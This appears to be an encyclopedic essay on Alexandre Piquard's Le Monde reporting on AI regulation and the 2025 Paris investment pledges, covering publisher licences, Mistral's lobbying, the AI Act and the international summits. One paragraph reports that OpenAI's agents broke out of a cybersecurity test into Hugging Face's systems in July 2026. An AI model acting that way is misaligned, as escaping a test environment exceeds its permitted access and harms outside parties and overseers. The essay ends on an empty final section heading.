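# Alexandre Piquard's reporting on AI in Le Monde

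## The reporter, the newspaper and its interests in AI

Alexandre Piquard reports on technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), for the French daily newspaper Le Monde. Piquard's articles appear in the business pages and cover AI mostly as a matter of companies, money and law.

The account that follows relies on two of those articles. *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l’IA* (2023), or "From Brussels to London, rival routes to regulating AI", ran on 24 October 2023 on page 16 of the print edition, under the heading "Économie et entreprise". In it, Piquard compared the plans of the European Union, the United Kingdom, the G7 and the United States. *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* (2025) appeared in the economics section of the newspaper's website on 9 February 2025. It covers the €109 billion in private investment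 that President Emmanuel Macron announced on the eve of an international AI summit in Paris.

### Three terms

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, can do many different tasks, including drafting a letter, translating a contract and writing a computer program. Some writers call it a "foundation model". Its developer trains it on a very large body of text or images. A regulator can ask what harm a system with a single use, such as sorting job applications, might do, but the maker of a general-purpose model often cannot know what its customers will use it for.

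This difference matters for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and has been in force since August 2024. The law regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. As Piquard summarised the draft, it bans some uses outright, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and subliminal manipulation techniques. Other uses, such as self-driving cars, sorting CVs and deciding on bank loans, count as high-risk. For these, the law requires, for instance, that errors and discriminatory bias be kept to a minimum and that the quality of the training data be checked. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme, and in October 2023 legislators were still arguing over what to require of their makers.

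Mistral AI is a Paris company that makes such models. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google's DeepMind laboratory, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two former researchers at Facebook's parent company, Meta. They raised more than a billion euros within a year, according to Fortune (2025). The company has a chatbot, Le Chat, and Glover writes in *Mistral AI* that it offers both commercial and open-source models. Piquard mentions Mistral in both of his articles, in 2023 as a start-up worried about strict rules and in 2025 as the future owner of a data centre, a building full of computers that train and run AI models.

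### Xavier Niel's shareholding

Xavier Niel founded the French telecoms group Iliad, has backed French AI companies and owns a stake in Le Monde. In the February 2025 article, Piquard listed Iliad among several French companies that Macron had named as investors, and added in parentheses "fondé par Xavier Niel, actionnaire à titre individuel du Monde". "À titre individuel" means that Niel holds the shares personally and not through Iliad.

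The ten-word parenthesis discloses the connection where it matters, so readers can discount the sentence accordingly. It does not show how large Niel's stake in the newspaper is, what votes come with it, or whether an editor has ever handled a story about Iliad differently because of it. If an owner does influence a newspaper, the most likely sign is a story that never ran or that ran short, and a disclosure can only appear in a published story. The parenthesis also presents Niel only as the founder of Iliad and does not mention that he has put money into other AI companies.

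Piquard shows no sign of favouring Iliad in the passage. He includes it in a list of investors, with its sum and the date of its announcement, and adds no praise.

The article also mentions OpenAI, another company with ties to the newspaper. Macron had likened the French total to Stargate, the American data-centre project for which OpenAI and three partners had announced 500 billion dollars, and Piquard explained the reference. Le Monde had by then been licensing its journalism to OpenAI for almost eleven months, but the article does not mention this. The omission is less serious than leaving out Niel would have been, since OpenAI comes up only in Macron's comparison, but it means that the parenthesis about Niel was not a full list of the newspaper's interests in the story.

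### Licences with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta

A licence of this kind lets an AI company use a publisher's articles, usually for money. It can cover training, in which the developer uses the articles to build a model, and retrieval, in which a finished model looks up an article to help answer a user's question. Publishers tend to restrict training more tightly than retrieval, and Le Monde's own contracts differ on training.

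Le Monde announced its agreement with OpenAI on 13 March 2024. The law firm DDG, in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), contrasted it with the New York Times's decision to sue OpenAI less than three months earlier. In its announcement, which also covered the Spanish group Prisa Media, OpenAI promised ChatGPT users summaries with attribution and links to the original articles, and said the publishers' content would also contribute to the training of its models. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, called the partnership a way to bring reliable information to AI users while protecting the newspaper's revenue. Verdict noted that the parties did not disclose the price.

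Le Monde next made a deal with Perplexity, an American company with an AI search engine. Reuters' *France's Le Monde enters into content partnership with AI startup Perplexity* (2025) dates it to 14 May 2025. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Snares 'Le Monde,' Will Help Readers Find Answers To Questions*, this deal gives Perplexity narrower rights. Perplexity may not train a large language model on the articles, and it must include a link whenever it uses one in an answer. It pays Le Monde for this use and also provides Sonar, its answer engine, for the newspaper's site and apps, on the condition that the answers prove reliable and relevant. Le Monde told its readers that it would otherwise withdraw the tool.

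The third licence dates from December 2025, when Meta signed with about seven publishers, including Le Monde. Meta's AI assistant can draw on their articles in real time, with links. In *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*, Brooker (2026) reported these terms and Dreyfus's case for signing. Dreyfus told Brooker that the agreements had brought in a "significant amount of new revenue", and that Le Monde's stories lead to paid subscriptions 20 times more often on ChatGPT than on Facebook, and 50 times more often than on Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. In November 2026 Dreyfus also compared ChatGPT with Google searches, and the ratio was 13 to 1 in ChatGPT's favour, according to The Irish Times' *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership* (2026).

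Dreyfus gave Brooker ratios but no counts. A channel with few visitors can turn a large share of them into subscribers and still bring in very few. The figures also come from the executive who is urging other publishers to sign. The value of the licence money is clearer. Digital-only subscribers brought Le Monde €72 million in 2025, while its newsroom of 570 people cost an estimated €81 million. Management wants digital subscriptions to cover the cost of the newsroom by 2027. Even a licence worth a few million euros a year would be significant compared with the €9 million gap.

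Le Monde shares 25% of its revenue from the three licences with its staff journalists, all of whom are to receive a yearly bonus, Brooker reported in April 2026. Journalists who write about OpenAI or Meta therefore have a share in what those companies pay. The bonus gives them little incentive to slant any particular article, because it goes to the whole staff and favourable coverage earns its author nothing extra. But the newsroom would lose money if a licence lapsed. It is unclear whether the scheme already existed in February 2025.

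Six months after Le Monde's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI had partnered with large foreign groups such as Axel Springer and News Corp but with no other French publisher, although the national publishers' associations had asked for an agreement, according to *De l’internet à l’IA* (2024). The news agency AFP, in Blick's *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026), described Le Monde as the only French newspaper with such a deal until 16 November 2026. That day, the media division of the luxury group LVMH, whose 17 titles include Le Parisien and the business daily Les Echos, also signed. Le Figaro's publisher followed two days later with an agreement that OpenAI said covers both current reporting and the archive.

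When Piquard's first article appeared in October 2023, Le Monde had none of the three licences. By the second, in February 2025, it was the only French newspaper with an OpenAI licence, and had neither of the other two. Mistral, the AI company with the largest part in the French side of the story, has an agreement with AFP.

### Copyright and the press

Publishers sign licences while the law is unsettled. In a report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, deputies described how AI providers collect press articles from the internet, mostly without asking first, and use them to feed their chatbots' answers. Publishers call this looting. The deputies called the situation unacceptable and primarily blamed the imprecision of European law, in particular the AI Act's provisions on copyright.

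Rights holders and AI providers tried and failed to settle the matter in a national consultation. A bill then came before the upper house that would create a legal presumption that AI providers have used cultural content, as Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* explains. An author who sues would normally have to show that a company used a particular work, which is hard without access to the training data. The presumption would shift the burden of proof, so the company would have to show that it did not use the work. The bill seems to have failed. A headline in ActuIA's *Mistral AI* records the dismissal in the Assemblée of a "Darcos Bill", apparently the same one. If so, rights holders would be left with the AI Act.

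Meanwhile, pressure on publishers has grown. Blick reported that visits to news sites fell after Google launched its AI summaries in France in the summer of 2026. A publisher that refuses to license its articles may lose readers to a chatbot anyway, which helps to explain why LVMH's titles and Le Figaro changed their position on licensing.

Piquard's two articles contain one sentence on copyright. Piquard wrote that the compromise negotiators were discussing in October 2023 would require makers of general-purpose models to give an assurance that they had taken measures to respect copyright in their training content. The sentence does not mention newspapers. At that time, Le Monde had the same interest in that requirement as any other publisher with articles online.

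### AI in the French press before ChatGPT

Companies can shape coverage by supplying the news, which is simpler than owning a newspaper or paying it. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis studied how far this happened in France between 2012 and 2022. The press articles in the study stop in June 2022, five months before the launch of ChatGPT and sixteen months before Piquard's article on regulation. The study can therefore serve as a comparison for Piquard's work but not as evidence about it.

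Tsimpoukis collected 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, including 2,113 from Le Monde, and about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. A program split the texts into segments and grouped those in which the same words occurred together more often than expected by chance. Tsimpoukis interpreted each group as a "frame", a way of talking about AI. For the newspaper articles, a second program extracted the names of people and organisations and mapped which ones appeared together in more than 30 articles.

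Press coverage rose most sharply in 2018, when Macron announced a national AI strategy. From 2016 to 2019, frames about the world economy and the large American and Chinese technology companies made up 18% of the press corpus. Government announcements, conferences and public money for start-ups made up another 22.55%. The map of names had four main clusters: technology companies, French and European politicians and institutions, carmakers, and the defence and aerospace industry. Only one small cluster stood apart: the left-wing newspaper L'Humanité, the trade union CGT, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee. Tsimpoukis concluded that companies and government had put AI on the agenda and that their sources and quotations dominated the coverage.

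The conclusion is plausible but somewhat stronger than the count supports. A newspaper that attacks Google prints its name as often as one that repeats its press releases. The choice of newspapers also matters, since half of the articles came from Les Échos and La Tribune, business dailies that one would expect to write about companies.

Tsimpoukis did find dissent, which grew over time. Earlier warnings had been general, but a trial of facial recognition at the Nice carnival in 2019 drew criticism of a specific system in a specific place. On X in 2020–2022, a far-right and conspiracy-minded group made up 4.36% of users, while critics of technology and left-leaning users made up 1.71%. The newspapers' coverage also diverged. Le Monde, Libération, La Croix and L'Humanité came to share a vocabulary of facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while Les Échos, La Tribune and Le Figaro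 wrote more about the economy, innovation and national policy. Piquard's articles cover both regulation and investment, so they do not fit neatly into either group. Tsimpoukis found that the older coverage did not address the environmental impact of AI, but Piquard's February 2025 article ends by discussing the electricity that the new data centres would need.

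## October 2023: rival plans to regulate AI

Piquard's article on regulation ran on 24 October 2023, the day European negotiators hoped to reach a political agreement on the AI Act and eight days before the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was to open an international summit on AI safety. Piquard described politicians as racing both to control AI and to promote it, while OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta raced to build it. Pajot (2024), a researcher at the French foreign ministry's policy planning centre, wrote that few technologies had ever moved to the centre of international discussions as AI did in 2023.

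### Three routes

The European Union had chosen binding rules for different uses of AI, but the Parliament and the member states were still looking for a compromise on general-purpose models. According to *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l’IA*, they were considering obligations for only the most important models. A model would qualify if its training had taken more than a set amount of computation, or if it had more than a set number of users or business customers in the EU. Piquard attributed these details to a document cited by Contexte, a French news service on policymaking.

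The British government had chosen to focus on what Piquard called the risks judged most existential. A draft declaration for the summit, which Piquard knew of through the news site Euractiv, named two such risks, deliberate misuse (for instance, to produce cyberattacks or biological weapons) and loss of human control over an AI system. Five days earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) had reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak wanted the other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". "Existential" is a loose word for these risks. A permanent loss of control would be an existential risk, but most cyberattacks would not, and an objection to worrying about loss of control may not apply to cyberattacks.

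Piquard described the third route as a middle way. The G7 was discussing a code of conduct, and the largest AI companies had accepted "voluntary commitments" in Washington. These were non-binding, like the British plan, and covered AI in general, like the European one.

Piquard made three factual errors, none of which affects the argument. He dated the Washington commitments to June 2023, and wrote that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic founded an association for makers of the most powerful models that same month. The White House announced the commitments on 21 July, and the companies announced the association, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July. He also placed the summit in London, but it took place at Bletchley Park, some 70 kilometres away.

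Piquard's description of the American approach as voluntary was correct when he wrote it but out of date six days later. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Piquard asked whether the strategies complemented or hindered each other. The French digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot and the European commissioner Věra Jourová had decided to attend the British summit because they considered its work on extreme risks complementary to the AI Act. Most others in the article were less satisfied.

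### The voices in the article

Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the AI Act, saw no contradiction between the British initiative and the law, but he thought voluntary commitments were not enough, "as we saw with social networks". He also said that large companies have an interest in focusing the conversation on distant, existential risks, because this draws attention away from immediate, practical problems. Legislators have limited time, and a company facing questions about bias or copyright may well prefer to discuss superintelligence. Tudorache had an interest too, since the law he was steering through Parliament dealt mainly with the immediate problems.

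Others saw the law itself as a threat. Numeum, a lobby group for French digital companies, warned of a "carcan dangereux pour l'innovation" (a dangerous straitjacket for innovation), and Piquard reported that President Macron and Mistral shared the concern. Adrienne Williams of DAIR, a non-profit that researches AI ethics, instead regretted that negotiators had "diluted" the Parliament's version, which had imposed stricter rules on models of all sizes.

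Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, feared that a debate about future superintelligences would lead to restrictions on open-source models, which Meta published and the start-up Hugging Face hosted. He called the debate on existential risk premature until someone builds a system that approaches the intelligence of a cat. His argument applies to loss of control but not to misuse, because a chatbot could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen without understanding the world as well as a cat does.

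The article quotes no researcher who worries about extreme risks, and Piquard's own wording also leans away from their view. Piquard called the open letters of spring 2023 "alarmistes" and wrote that the British approach "épouse aussi les discours des géants du secteur" (also adopts the industry giants' way of talking). The evidence for the second remark is that the summit was about "frontier" models, a term the four companies had used for their association, but the shared term does not show who persuaded whom.

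Piquard's summaries of the letters are less accurate. He wrote that one called for a pause in AI and the other said AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war. The first, from March 2023, asked only for a six-month halt to the development of the next generation of systems. The second, which Fortune (2023) printed in full, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. This is a claim about what deserves attention, so a person could sign it and still think nuclear war far more likely to kill us.

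Piquard had written about some of the ideas behind these worries four months earlier, in *Derrière l'intelligence artificielle, le retour d'utopies technologiques* (13 June 2023). The article deals with technology leaders such as Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. Its introduction says they have returned to a Promethean, even messianic tone after a defensive period for the industry. It traces their ideas to transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who will live far in the future, and adds that critics consider these ideas dangerous. The article opens with Altman's remark that technology can restore optimism by creating abundance, so it starts from the industry's promises, whereas the October reporting started from the fears of the industry and others.

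### The reply from the worried side

Many of the people who signed the letters had no company's interests to protect. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal signed both. Geoffrey Hinton signed the second in the same month that he announced he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Of the three, Piquard quoted only LeCun, who dismissed the risk and was the only one then employed by a large technology company.

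Tudorache's explanation does not fit the academics, since they had no companies whose immediate problems they might want legislators to forget. But academics also have interests, because a frightening subject can bring them attention and funding.

It fits the companies better. Altman did not sign the March letter, which would have stopped work at OpenAI, and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He did sign the May statement, which contained no specific demands. An executive's signature on a text that doesn't require the company to change anything is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe either, since a risk can be real even when someone profits from talking about it.

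The people who played down the risk had interests of their own. Meta wanted to keep publishing its models, and Mistral wanted lighter rules for a product it had just begun to release. According to the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam, Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, argued that compliance is a fixed cost that large American platforms absorb more easily than European start-ups. Mistral has five people working on compliance, which he called manageable for a company valued at €12 billion but much less so for smaller ones.

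### Cédric O and the resistance of November 2023

The negotiators did not reach their agreement on 24 October. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead.

Mensch argued for this position in a statement that Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on 16 November. He compared a foundation model with the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but legislators ban the malware rather than the language. He argued that a model likewise has no use of its own, so the law should regulate what people do with it. The comparison only partly holds, because C gives no help to someone who does not know how to write malware, while a model can supply the knowledge, and its developer influences through training how readily it does so. A business that buys access to the model cannot inspect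 or redo that training. Mensch went further in 2024, when he told Time magazine that he saw no risk at all in releasing models openly. Yet a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after its release cannot recall the copies.

Mistral also had unusually good access to the French government through Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 with him in charge of EU relations, and that he played a key role in pushing the French government to oppose rules for foundation models. He had also initiated an open letter with the chair of Airbus and a German venture investor, in which 150 European companies called the AI Act a threat to Europe's competitiveness. In 2026, he testified under oath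 at the Assemblée nationale that he had cofounded Mistral.

This changes how one reads Piquard's sentence about the "straitjacket". He named a lobby group, the president and a start-up as if each had reached the same view separately, and did not mention O, who connected the start-up with the president. That connection does not prove that O changed Macron's mind, since a president who wants French AI companies to grow already has reason to dislike strict rules. But it became a political issue in France. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) describes senators attacking the government's position in December for weak protection of copyright and the alleged influence of a lobbyist with a conflict of interest.

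On 27 November, Le Monde published an op-ed from the other side of the debate, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). It argued that the European regulation must cover the most capable models and that giving up on ambitious rules would weaken Europe's position.

Mistral appealed to politicians partly as a potential European champion with open models. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* later revealed that the company had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. When the two announced the deal in February 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that Mistral's new flagship model, Mistral Large, would not be open. Both facts weaken the claim that lighter rules would serve European independence, though they don't refute Mensch's argument about engines and uses.

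### What the final law took from the compromise

Parliament and member states reached their deal on 9 December 2023. According to Arnould's *Comprendre l'AI Act*, Parliament adopted the text in March 2024, the Council of member states followed on 21 May, and the law entered into force on 1 August.

All makers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some relief for open-source models. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A machine doing a million billion of these per second would need about 317 years, so developers use thousands of chips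 at once. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its numbers of users and business customers.

That is very close to what Piquard had described in October: a compute threshold, user numbers, business customers and a copyright duty. The similarity helps in judging how much the November campaign achieved. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" and diluted the requirements. It also found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. But France, Germany and Italy did not get the codes of conduct they had wanted in place of binding rules, and much of the dilution had already happened by the time Williams complained about it to Piquard. Lobbying may well have contributed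 to that earlier dilution, since O and the 150 companies were active from the summer, and it may have kept the threshold higher.

In December 2023 the threshold was far above anything Mistral had released. Mistral was one of the companies that had warned of a regulatory straitjacket that October, but Mensch soon told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", a remark that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes. *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by March 2025 he was calling the Act premature and too focused on technology but workable, and said Europe had bigger problems.

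### From Bletchley to the code of practice

The summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 brought more than a hundred politicians, executives, academics and campaigners to Bletchley Park. According to Jones (2023), in *Key Takeaways from the Global AI Safety Summit*, the two main results were a declaration in which the participating countries agreed to work together on the risks of AI, and a British AI Safety Institute to test new frontier models. Sunak got the word "catastrophic" into the declaration, and both the United States and China signed it.

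*Bletchley Park AI Summit: Global Concertation and Smart Lobbying* (2023), a commentary from the French foreign policy institute IRIS, soon made the same complaint that Tudorache had made to Piquard. It objected that the organisers had built the agenda around the most extreme risks, although making models more reliable was a much more general problem and manipulation also needed attention.

Piquard had mentioned a British plan for a "Giec de l'IA", an AI counterpart to the IPCC, the panel that informs governments about climate science. The countries at Bletchley commissioned a report on the state of the science and chose Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not do this for the AI report. The scientists are therefore freer, but no government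 has committed itself to their conclusions.

The next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day the Council adopted the AI Act. There, sixteen companies, including Mistral, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their frontier models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below limits that each company would set for itself in advance. The promises were voluntary, so Tudorache's objection still applied.

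The EU then turned part of this into a method for complying with the law. *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (Ho-Dac, 2024) explains that organisations have to comply with the Act in stages. The duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The code of practice, published the month before, describes how they can meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires developers to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

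Three of the four were on the British agenda in October 2023. Piquard had asked whether the routes would complement or obstruct each other. For Brussels and London the answer is fairly clear, because the EU absorbed the British concerns into its own law. The officials who had called the approaches complementary were closer to right than those who expected talk of extreme risks to crowd out everything else.

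Developers may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then find another way to show that they comply. Mistral signed it days after joining other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

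### Mistral and the market-power argument in 2026

Mistral also claimed that talk of risk serves large companies. In June 2026 Mensch accused American competitors of "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing. According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop others from catching up. Whereas Tudorache had suspected big companies of using distant risks to avoid regulation of present ones, Mensch suspected them of using the risks to obtain regulation that they could afford and their rivals could not.

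Events since then have fit Mensch's version better. By July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagreed about Washington's role. Companies that only wanted to distract legislators would be unlikely to ask for outside testers. But people who believe their own warnings about the danger could be expected to propose the same plans. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's approach to regulation and its way of talking about risk in a long post that August. The effect of any such rules would depend largely on which developers they cover. A testing requirement for every developer would favour the largest, while one that starts at a high compute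 threshold, as in the AI Act, would leave small developers alone.

In September, as calls in the United States to slow AI down grew louder, Mistral told the news agency AFP in a statement that some companies were using the moment to strengthen their market position ("pour renforcer leur position de marché" in Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). Estado de Minas' *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores* (2026) gives more of the statement, in which Mistral accused these companies of promoting regulations designed to favour them over their competitors. Mistral also acknowledged that models become powerful actors once they have tools and some freedom to act, and that negligent deployment of AI agents had already had serious consequences. It proposed suitable computing infrastructure, oversight and strict separation of access rights. At the end of the month, Mensch told CNBC that the American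 safety debate had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down, according to Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026).

The word negligence had a recent example in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the start-up that Piquard had named in 2023 as a supporter of open models. The newsletter *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) noted that OpenAI afterwards paused training for two weeks and tightened its security. Mensch can fairly call this carelessness by one company, but his 2023 proposal to regulate uses rather than models would probably not have covered it, because it happened during a developer's own testing, before any customer had used the agents.

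## February 2025: the Paris summit, €109 billion and the French AI companies

The third international summit on AI, after Bletchley Park and Seoul, opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The evening before, President Macron said on France 2 television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France "in the coming years". Piquard reported the announcement the same day, called the figure very large, and explained that it was mainly for data centres, whose chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

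### What the €109 billion contained

The biggest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates, which had promised €30 to 50 billion three days earlier for a campus of data centres at an unknown location. One of its developers would be MGX, an Emirati fund that had also invested in Stargate. Brookfield, a Canadian fund, had promised €20 billion by 2030 for a huge data centre at Cambrai, in the north, and for related equipment and renewable energy. Iliad had announced €3 billion, including €2.5 billion for data centres. Mistral said its data centre in the Essonne, south of Paris, would cost "several billion". Bpifrance, the public investment bank, had promised €10 billion for French AI by 2029.

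The first three sums add up to €53 to 73 billion, leaving €36 to 56 billion. The article accounts for only a little of that remainder, with a few billion from Mistral and contributions from Orange and Thales for which Macron gave no sums. Piquard did not say whether the total included Bpifrance's money. It probably did not, because Macron described the €109 billion as private investment, foreign and French, in his speech to the summit, which Vie publique has published.

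Some of the rest had been pledged before the summit. Reuters's list of the pledges includes €6 billion from Amazon for cloud infrastructure by 2031, but Amazon had already pledged more than €1.2 billion of that in May 2024 at Choose France, Macron's annual meeting for foreign investors.

The total is also less exact than it looks, because it has to include a single figure for the Emirati pledge, whose low and high figures are €20 billion apart. If the president's office counted the high figure and the Emirates spend the low one, €109 billion becomes €89 billion even if every project goes ahead.

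### The comparison with Stargate

Macron called the €109 billion "the equivalent for France" of Stargate's $500 billion, which Piquard converted to €485 billion. In a longer version of the quotation, in Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France*, he added that "it's the same ratio", without saying what the investments were being measured against.

He was about right per inhabitant. The United States has some 340 million people and France about 68 million, so Stargate comes to roughly €1,430 per American and the French total to €1,600 per French resident. The French total is about 3.7% of France's annual GDP, while Stargate is about 1.7% of America's, so €50 billion would have matched Stargate as a share of the economy.

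Piquard did not test the comparison with Stargate. Stargate was a single project that its backers meant to finish in four years, while the €109 billion was everything the French government could count, on timetables that ran as late as 2031. A fair comparison would include the other American data centres. Microsoft alone had said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres in a single financial year, more than half of it in the United States.

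Some people in France thought the sum was too small. In a policy paper published that month, the Groupe d’études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, put the French target at €250 to 300 billion.

### Public money and the AI commission

A year earlier, a government commission had recommended a plan that relied much more on the state. Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, had set up the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle in September 2023 under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who later organised the Paris summit as Macron's envoy. Mensch, LeCun and Cédric O were all members, so three opponents of strict rules for AI models were also advising the government on supporting the industry. In its March 2024 report, the commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Three days before Piquard's article, Anne Rodier and Jules Thomas wrote in Le Monde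 about the report's estimate that AI could directly replace 5% of jobs and the commission's call for a national agreement between employers and unions.

The state has not spent on that scale. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told deputies in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026) that France had committed €2.5 billion of public funds to its national AI strategy since 2018. That is half of what the commission wanted for one year. She said the state could not finance everything and cited the €109 billion as the private sector's share. But private investors, who can earn rent from a data centre, have little reason to pay for public research or for retraining office workers.

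Kyutai, a non-profit research laboratory in Paris, is an exception. According to Kyutai (2023), it started with nearly €300 million, including €100 million each from Iliad and the shipping group CMA CGM, and a contribution from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. This is less than 0.3% of the €109 billion Macron announced.

### Clean electricity and crowded grids

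Asked about the environmental cost, Macron replied that nuclear power gave France the most decarbonised energy in Europe, so these were "des data centers propres" (clean data centres). He added that they would take no electricity from households because France exports it. Piquard then raised two objections. First, data centres cluster in a few places, and people were already debating whether the grids around Paris and in Marseille could cope; Marseille had considered a moratorium on new projects. Second, electric cars and new factories will also need power, so non-profits such as The Shift Project, which works on energy and climate, were warning of conflicts over who gets it.

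Macron's reply and these objections can all be true, because he was talking about carbon and the national electricity balance at the time, while the objections concern particular places and later years. An industry representative told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the Paris region holds about 70% of French data-centre capacity. A national electricity surplus helps there only if the power lines can carry it.

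The electricity surplus also looks small compared with data centre developers' plans. In May 2026, Mensch put it at nearly 9 gigawatts on average (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor) in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026). In January, developers wanted 28.6 gigawatts and had a site and a commitment to connect it for 5.8, according to the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026).

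The grid operator RTE seems to expect that most of this will never run. *Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026) reports RTE's forecast that data centres will triple their share of French electricity use to 4% by 2035. Four per cent of today's consumption averages about 2 gigawatts. Data centres draw less than the maximum they reserve, but that hardly explains such a large gap. Either the forecast is out of date or developers are reserving far more capacity than they will build. If RTE is right, Macron's answer holds for the country as a whole and the problems will be local.

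Piquard concluded that investments on this scale risked blurring another of the summit's messages, about "durable" or "frugale" AI, and that they suggested instead a race for power with the United States and China. The News International's *Macron beats French investment drum ahead of AI summit* similarly remarked that one could have mistaken the announcements for Choose France.

A defender of the plan could reply that efficient models need data centres too. The two messages are compatible if "frugal" means less electricity per answer, but not if it means less electricity overall. More efficient models may even lead people to ask for so many more answers that total consumption rises. David Larousserie and Nicolas Six had described this rebound effect in Le Monde on 3 February. They also quoted Gaël Varoquaux, a French computer scientist who had sat on the AI commission and who disputed that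 large models are useful for many practical tasks.

Later policy fits Piquard's reading. Parliament cut the electricity tax for data centres again in the 2026 budget, and in April 2026 it passed a law that, according to Lahaye, lets data centre developers bypass some environmental and planning rules.

### Safety at the summit

Piquard's February article is about money and does not discuss AI safety. Larousserie and Six had covered Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* six days earlier, including the concern that recent progress made a loss of control more likely. But someone who read only Piquard's article would not learn that the summits had begun as a meeting about extreme risks.

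Safety had been the centre of the programme, but the organisers made it one topic among several. They changed the name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" and added work, culture, the public interest and the environment. On governance, according to Bird & Bird's *Paris AI Summit*, participants wanted to coordinate the many existing initiatives and did not propose a single new one. The final declaration, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but it contained no new commitment on dangerous models.

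About sixty countries, including France, India and China, signed the summit declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Amodei, whose company Anthropic had wanted more attention to the risks, called the summit a missed opportunity.

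### What investors had built by late 2026

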